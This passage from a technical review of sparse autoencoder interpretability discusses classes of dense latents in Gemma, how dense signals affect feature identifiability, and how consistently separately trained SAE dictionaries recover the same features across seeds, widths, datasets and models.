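Context-binding latents are the most surprising and doubtful class. They fire on long stretches of text about one topic, but the topic changes from one document to the next. For example, a pair of these latents in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register that marks whichever idea is currently active.

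In a test of this, Gemma continued a text normally and then with its activations pushed toward each member of a pair. Another language model compared each continuation with both members' passages from the same text and judged which it resembled. For a pair in layer 13, when pushing changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% of the time, compared with roughly half expected from pure noise. For the casino pair, the judging model rated 4% of cases unclear when given passages from the same text and 71% when given passages from other texts.

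A register would produce that contrast. We would also expect it from a latent with a fixed but very abstract meaning, such as "the specific thing under discussion", since passages from other documents would then have little visible in common. Explanations based on a single document tend to be too specific for any latent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their figures for unclear verdicts come from the pairs that did best in the pushing experiment.

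Some dense latents affect how certain the model is rather than which token it predicts. A language model's last step multiplies the activation vector by an unembedding matrix to score every possible next token, and some directions in activation space hardly affect any score. Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lies in the ten directions with the least effect. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had a share above 0.2. Three quarters of these were dense, and those made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

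A direction with no direct effect on the scores can still affect the prediction, because the model rescales the activation vector to a standard length before computing the scores. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3 and the perpendicular part that doesn't has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. Removing the perpendicular part then multiplies every score by 5/3, which makes the prediction more confident. The combined activation of one pair of these latents correlated strongly with the prediction's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair's direction, the entropy fell, but it fell much less when they held the rescaling fixed. This is the strongest evidence for any of the classes because it includes an intervention and a mechanism. But other latents of this kind had almost no effect on entropy, and their function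 is unknown.

Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues calculated each latent's effect on the scores from its decoder direction and looked at the 100 tokens it affects most. For one latent in layer 25 that fires on 16% of tokens, 98 of those 100 start with R. They found 114 alphabet latents in that layer, of which 21 were dense. The others are often more specific, such as one for tokens starting with "br" that fires on 0.6% of tokens. Alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer, just before the model outputs a token.

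The part-of-speech class is less convincing. Some dense latents in early layers fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which Sun and colleagues call meaningful words. They measured how well this category predicts firing by averaging the share of firings that occur on meaningful words and the share of non-firing tokens that are not meaningful words. The average was about 0.8 for many latents, where chance is 0.5. They chose this broad category after narrower ones predicted firing less well, which makes the fit less impressive.

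The last class is a pair of latents that reconstructs most of the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. Its meaning is unclear. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, described dense latents in general as aligned with the main directions of variance. The later study found this alignment only with the first component. Most other dense latents had little of their length even in the top five components combined, so a few dense latents in a sparse code are not simply a small version of the PCA-like solution at high L0.

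The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues tested one SAE per layer, using cutoffs they chose for illustration, and some latents passed more than one test.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary observations of interpretable dense latents in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's neuron layers instead of reconstructing its activations. Anthropic had plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest latents, including ones for content words, newlines and commas. These dense latents remained even though the transcoder had 30 million latents, enough to divide a dense latent into many specific ones. There were no opposed pairs. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, for places where a sentence might end and places where it probably won't, had a cosine similarity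 of only −0.14. This doesn't contradict the results on SAEs, because a transcoder's latents represent steps in a computation, and two opposite values of a quantity need not have opposite effects.

### What dense signals do to identifiability

A dense feature also makes sparse features harder to identify, because it is active whenever they are, as "animal" is whenever "dog" is. Suppose the dense feature has direction u and a varying strength c, and a rare feature has direction w and strength a. For any number t, replacing w with w + tu and c with c − ta changes neither the activation vector nor the number of active latents. Limiting the number of active latents therefore cannot determine how much of u belongs in the rare feature's direction.

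The ambiguity remains when an opposed pair of latents represents u. Each latent fires on at most half of the tokens, but one or the other fires on almost every token, and together they can represent c − ta whatever its sign. Measuring the density of each latent separately therefore underestimates the problem.

An L1 penalty does determine the value of t. If u and w are perpendicular and c is equally likely to be positive or negative whether or not the rare feature is active, the penalty is lowest at the correct value, t = 0. If c is usually positive when the rare feature is active, a small positive t lowers the total activation, so some mixing is favored, much as it was on artificial data when the L0 was too low.

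Dense features are also hard to separate from each other, as are any features that always occur together. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the individual features inside it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace was stable across training runs but the individual latents were not.

Dense features also interfere with others far more often. Since interference depends on the squared strengths of the active features, a feature active on half of all tokens contributes on average 500 times as much as an equally strong one active on 0.1% of them. An offset can remove the constant part of this interference but not the part that varies between tokens. A network can reduce the interference by leaving more space between a dense feature's direction and the others, as the small ReLU networks did when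 one of five features became denser.

Dense latents also use up part of an SAE's L0. The 21 dense alphabet latents in layer 25 were 20% of that layer's dense latents, so there were about 105 in all. Each fired on more than 10% of tokens, so together they contributed at least 10 active latents on an average token. With an L0 of 100, that would be at least a tenth of the total from 0.6% of the dictionary. A TopK SAE allows a fixed number of active latents per token, so each dense latent that fires leaves one fewer for rare features.

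A dense latent carries most of its information in how strongly it fires. Whether a position latent with a density of 40% fires gives slightly less than one bit of information on average, whereas its strength could distinguish the tenth token from the fiftieth. Tests that consider only whether a latent fires, such as token patterns and F1 scores, miss most of this information. TopK can also cut off the weaker values, and Gao and colleagues suspected it did this to both position latents in GPT-2 small. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring position along the latent's direction, whether or not the latent fired.

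### Modeling the dense part separately

The simplest change is to let latents be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both ends of a scale such as negative and positive sentiment. Dorrell reports that opposed pairs of latents disappear with this activation function. But the signal remains dense. Two latents that each fire on just under half of the tokens become one that fires on nearly all of them, and L0 stays the same.

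A signed latent also does not necessarily represent a concept and its opposite. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE whose latents can take positive or negative values. After training, some latents took both signs and others took only one. Two-sided latents were more useful at some places in the network than at others. The paper gives examples from six SAEs but says that they were selected and do not show that the two signs generally have opposite meanings.

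Some dense signals may need several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that when a feature occupies a subspace, an L1 penalty favors using more directions within the subspace than it has dimensions. Each extra latent fires on only some of the feature's values, so a wide SAE could split a dense signal into many sparser latents without finding any new features. Smith and colleagues saw the same risk in their frequency penalty. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* proposes learning each such subspace as a unit.

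Sun and colleagues suggest going further and reserving part of the autoencoder for dense subspaces. In its simplest form, such a model would be

$$\hat x = b + U c + W a$$

where U contains a small number of dense directions, the coefficients c can take any values on every token, and only a has to be sparse. For a fixed U, the best c reconstructs everything that lies in the dense subspace, so W only has to explain the rest. The SAE that Sun and colleagues trained after removing the dense subspace is in effect the sparse half of this model, and it had very few dense latents.

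With this separation, the sparse latents would no longer show how much of each feature lies in the dense subspace U, so the separation avoids the ambiguity in t instead of resolving it. If U had 100 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a feature with a random direction would lose only about 4% of its squared length, but a feature that lay mostly inside U would almost vanish from the sparse part. The separation also requires choosing U. The directions with the most variance would be easy to choose, but apart from the first principal component, they are mostly not the directions of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found.

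## Whether separately trained dictionaries find the same features

If sparsity makes a network's features identifiable, dictionaries trained separately on the same activations should contain the same directions. Researchers can check this on a real language model without knowing its true features. But agreement alone is weak evidence that these directions are the true features, because a flaw in the training method can appear in every run. For example, when an SAE's L0 is too low, the training loss causes it to learn latents that mix features, regardless of its random initialization.

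### Deciding when two latents match

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) pair latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They run it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

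A simpler method matches each latent to its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a neighbor. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, comparing only decoder directions. When they tried one-to-one pairing as a check, it matched almost the same latents.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 rules out chance matches but still allows large differences between matched latents. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with a given latent. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46° apart, so "matching" latents could be rather different mixtures of the same features.

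Researchers can also compare when latents fire. Peng and colleagues correlate the activations of two latents over many texts, which works even for models with different numbers of dimensions. Nelson and colleagues pair latents by direction, then check how many of the latents active on a token are the same in both SAEs.

### Different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared just 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

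Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its firing well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

A latent can be correct even if it has no match in another run. Suppose a network has 100,000 rare features and each SAE learns a random 10,000 of them. A latent for a rare feature would then recur in another run only 10% of the time, even if every latent were correct. With enough runs, however, each of these latents would recur.

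Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell as they compared more SAEs, but the curve that best fitted the decline leveled off above zero. Nine runs are too few to establish where it levels off, but the result suggests that incomplete dictionaries explain only part of the disagreement between SAEs.

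Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Agreement was much better than in Pythia-160M, but the GPT-2 dictionaries were half as wide, their activations came from a different part of the network, and a latent could count as recurring even if the encoder directions did not match.

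The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Adding up the firing rates in each group shows that, of the 64 latents active on an average token (the L0), about 38 were stable and about 3 were unstable. Counting latents therefore makes the disagreement look larger than it is for a typical token.

Gerasimov and colleagues also removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction, taking out four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable ones' lower frequency. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

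How often a latent fires does not reliably predict whether it will recur in other training runs. In the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M, the most frequent latents recurred in every run and the rarest in none, but many latents that did not recur fired more often than some that recurred in every run.

### Width, L0 and the type of SAE

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. Agreement was also higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents recurred, but they used smaller SAEs with a ReLU instead of TopK.

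The comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 shows the same effects of L0 and SAE type with the number of latents fixed at 16,384:

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
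| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe the L1 result as a trade-off because the L1 SAE explains less variance at a similar L0. But the L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 is more stable than the TopK SAE with 32 active latents and explains nearly as much variance. JumpReLU also has fewer unstable latents than TopK at the same explained variance.

Higher agreement between runs does not make the L1 latents more accurate, because the L1 penalty also favors absorption, and every run could learn the same gap in a general latent. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a stricter limit on active latents (a lower L0) leaves fewer choices during training, so different runs end up closer together. But on artificial data, setting L0 too low made the latents worse, so choosing the L0 with the highest agreement could favor a consistently wrong dictionary.

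As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in the GPT-2 SAEs fell and then leveled off at about 8%. In both studies, all runs used the data in the same order, so dictionaries trained on different data could share fewer features.

Dictionaries that start from the same weights can agree more than they would if they started from different ones. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed. The shared seed probably contributed to another group's reported success in matching latents between adjacent layers in that collection.

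Researchers can also combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from different SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the latents most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, while one built from those least likely to recur did much worse. But the training made some latents less likely to recur, which suggests that less stable directions still help reconstruct the activations.

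### Random directions and random networks

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether high evaluation scores require learned directions. The experiments used activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension and an L0 between 80 and 320. One control kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept the encoder directions fixed. A third trained the decoder directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

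The controls scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 versus 0.72). They scored slightly higher (0.73 versus 0.72) on a test of changing one property of the model's output without affecting others. The difference in explained variance was larger, with 0.79 for the controls and 0.85 for the trained SAEs.

These scores therefore do not show that an SAE has found the network's features. They also do not show that its latents are random, because each control can still learn a lot. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can learn when each latent should fire. In the third control, a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have one of 0.6 with a learned feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

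Comparing runs could reveal a difference that the scores don't show. Suppose two latents from different runs start in perpendicular directions, and both move as far as the third control allows toward the same feature, which is perpendicular to both starting directions. Each latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, but their similarity to each other would be only 0.6², or 0.36, well below the usual threshold for a match.

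SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also produce interpretable latents. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that automated descriptions of these latents seemed plausible. This can happen because even a random network gives different words different activation vectors, so a latent can learn to detect a particular word.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this test on a GPT-2 with random weights and measured how often latents recurred across dictionaries. The descriptions could again score highly, but the share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, while many latents remained stable for the trained GPT-2. This is good evidence that the agreement between dictionaries depends on structure the network learned in training, though that structure need not consist of one direction per feature.

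### Consistent directions and consistent activations

In a 2025 position paper, Song and colleagues argued that interpretability research should prioritize features that recur across runs. According to Nelson and colleagues, they found TopK SAEs fairly stable, as measured by the cosine similarity of matched directions. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's results than it seems to, because the average can be high even when many matches are poor. If 60% of latents match with a cosine of 0.98 and the rest with 0.56, the average is 0.81, although 40% fall below the threshold of 0.7.

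Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can activate different latents even if they have the same dictionary directions and the same reconstruction error. In their construction, the dictionary contains the two axes of a plane and two other directions in the same plane. If activations can be negative, either pair can describe every point in the plane exactly, so the two SAEs can use different pairs.

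Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active on each token. The average similarity of matched directions was 0.81, but on a typical token only about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same in two runs. Allowing latents to be negative raised that number to about 31. The researchers had expected an improvement because signed latents remove the need for opposed pairs, which raise the dictionary's coherence.

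When Nelson and colleagues added a penalty on overlapping directions, it reduced the overlap on Pythia-160M but also lowered the number of shared latents from about 31 to 28. The same penalty increased agreement on the image model DINOv2. When the researchers used orthogonal matching pursuit to choose the active latents, agreement improved on both models. This suggests that the penalty made the sparse codes easier to recover, although the SAE's own encoder could not always benefit.

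The penalty comes from Nelson and colleagues' identifiability theorem. If two SAEs satisfy the approximate restricted isometry property, have sufficiently small reconstruction error and are trained on varied enough data, their directions and activations must nearly agree, up to order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, a computer check of the proof showed that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak, and Nelson's team replaced it.

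Their measurements support the theorem's condition only loosely. The isometry constant δ must be at least the square root of their overlap measure, which averaged 0.183 for the TopK SAE and 0.114 with the penalty. For some sets of latents, δ was therefore at least 0.43 without the penalty and 0.34 with it. The value without the penalty exceeds the limit of 0.41 in the classical condition for basis pursuit, and the largest deviations could be much worse. The reconstruction error was also far from zero.

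Standard benchmark scores barely reflect these differences in consistency. On Pythia-160M, all the SAE versions that Nelson and colleagues tested had sparse-probing accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909, though their agreement on active latents varied widely.

### When the dictionary grows

Changing a dictionary's size can also change which features it contains. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger SAE replace a general latent in a smaller one. For example, one of Anthropic's smaller SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had a latent for San Francisco, while a larger one had separate latents for places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. If splitting continued indefinitely, no dictionary size would give the network's basic features.

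Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, to test their prediction that common features persist as dictionaries grow. An embedding model represents a whole text as a single vector, so these results may not apply to the activation vectors of individual tokens.

They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. Of the 4,096 directions in one of the smaller SAEs, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Judged by when they fired, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents recurred. More frequent features were more likely to recur.

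These figures measure how much of a small dictionary reappears in larger ones. For Gemini, about 2,970 directions persist, equal to 2.3% of the latents in the largest SAE, so the two largest SAEs could still differ in most of their rare features.

The test also showed how general latents can disappear and return. Peng and colleagues chose the latent that best detected the prefix "a" in each Gemini SAE and checked whether it also fired for longer prefixes:

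| Latents in the SAE | Active per text | Fires for "ab" | Fires for "ap" | Fires for "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents had replaced the general "a" latent on most texts with these longer prefixes. The largest SAE had both the general latent and the specific ones. Peng and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but they also allowed more active latents as the dictionaries grew. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same limit as the largest ones, the general latent no longer disappeared. The experiment is therefore better evidence that too low an L0 causes splitting than that greater width reverses it.

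A small dictionary can also combine related features. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had separate latents for these subjects. Peng and colleagues treated the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for true features when they broke the smaller SAE's latent into parts, so their result does not show that the largest SAE's latents are indivisible. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which a second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, broke them into more specific parts.

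### Different training texts and different models

Features occur at different frequencies in different collections of text, but features common in two collections should appear in dictionaries trained on either. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different datasets, including one split between Wikipedia-based texts and other texts. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across datasets. Principal components matched less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

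The comparison with PCA shows that similar data alone do not guarantee matching directions. However, PCA is an easy baseline to beat on this test, because when the data vary almost equally along several directions, a small change in the data can rotate the principal components within the space they span. PCA may then find nearly the same space but different directions.

The results from different studies are hard to compare directly:

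| Study | Source of the vectors | Latents per SAE | What changed | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | starting weights | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | starting weights | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | starting weights | 75% on average |
| Peng and colleagues | embedding models | 16,384 | training texts | 26–59% |
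| Peng and colleagues | embedding models | 4,096 in the smaller SAE | dictionary size | about 70% in every larger SAE |

All five rows use a threshold of 0.7 and TopK SAEs, so neither explains the differences. The smaller dictionaries have the highest figures, as expected if SAEs agree mainly on common features. Experiments on artificial data support this explanation. In an experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* where feature frequencies varied widely, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and three other types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. But the rows also differ in model, layer and kind of activation, and no study has varied all of these separately.

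Peng and colleagues also compared the largest SAEs of the two embedding models. About 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, had a match in the other dictionary with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000. The matches included latents for specific subjects such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Agreement between different models is harder to explain as an accident of one network's activation space, but both models process similar human text, so their SAEs may partly be detecting the same patterns in that text.

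### Features that need more than one direction

Separate runs could also produce different latents because a feature occupies a plane or a larger subspace. SAEs may then find the same subspace but divide it into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable latents did not recur, but the subspace they occupied in one run closely matched the corresponding subspace in other runs.

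The effective rank of that subspace, which measures how many dimensions the directions substantially use, was 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Because the subspace was not especially small, the unstable latents could come from many different multidimensional features, or from other causes.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had random directions, while the other twenty all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different starting weights consistently recovered the first eighty, but latents for the other twenty recurred only about 25% of the time.

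Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this result. If 20 latents were spread evenly around the plane, each would be within 9° of a latent in any other run and would count as a match. Some latents must have clustered together or pointed partly outside the plane. Even four evenly spaced latents would always match at a cosine threshold of 0.7, because each would be within 45° of a latent in the other run. But in six dimensions, a latent can have a cosine of only 0.41 with the nearest axis of another run.

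In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1 SAEs on points around a circle. A few latents were enough to reconstruct the circle, but the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided it into shorter arcs. A large SAE might therefore use many latents to represent one common curved feature instead of learning rare ones.

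To see when this would happen, Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents to features. They assume that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. If feature i is active with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

If a one-dimensional feature is either off or on at a fixed strength, one latent is enough and more do not help. The best SAE then gives one latent to each of the most frequent features. For a curved feature $i$ that occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, suppose the loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. The benefit of another latent is then proportional to $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. The best allocation makes this benefit equal for all features, so $n_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. With β = 0.05, a feature that is 1,000 times as frequent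 as another receives about 720 times as many latents.

Suppose all features are of this kind and their frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The number of features discovered then grows in proportion to the number of latents if α is below β, and more slowly if α is above β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. Even a single curved feature can greatly reduce the number discovered. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most frequent feature was curved and all others were ordinary, and an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

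Real features may take up fewer latents because their strength varies. When Michaud and colleagues also varied the distance of the points from the origin, dividing the curve among more than about two latents per dimension no longer reduced the loss. Those two latents presumably represented the positive and negative directions of each axis. Most latents would then remain available for other features.

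Nobody knows α or β for a real network. Michaud and colleagues plotted latent frequencies in two Gemma Scope SAEs and measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is evidence against the harmful case. Latent frequencies also may not match feature frequencies, since absorption and splitting change how often latents fire.

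If many latents divide up a curve, they should have close neighbors in the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues found few latents with almost identical directions in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbor at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined more closely, those neighbors never fired. They found more near-duplicates in a vision model, though these could be copies that the L1 penalty did not discourage.

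Peng and colleagues argue that curves do not require a new kind of feature. If several ordinary features rise and fall together in a regular pattern, their sum can trace a curve even when their directions are unrelated. In the embedding models, small sets of latents reproduced such curves for dates and colors. This shows that one-dimensional features can describe some curves, but not whether the network uses those features separately or uses the whole curve as a unit.
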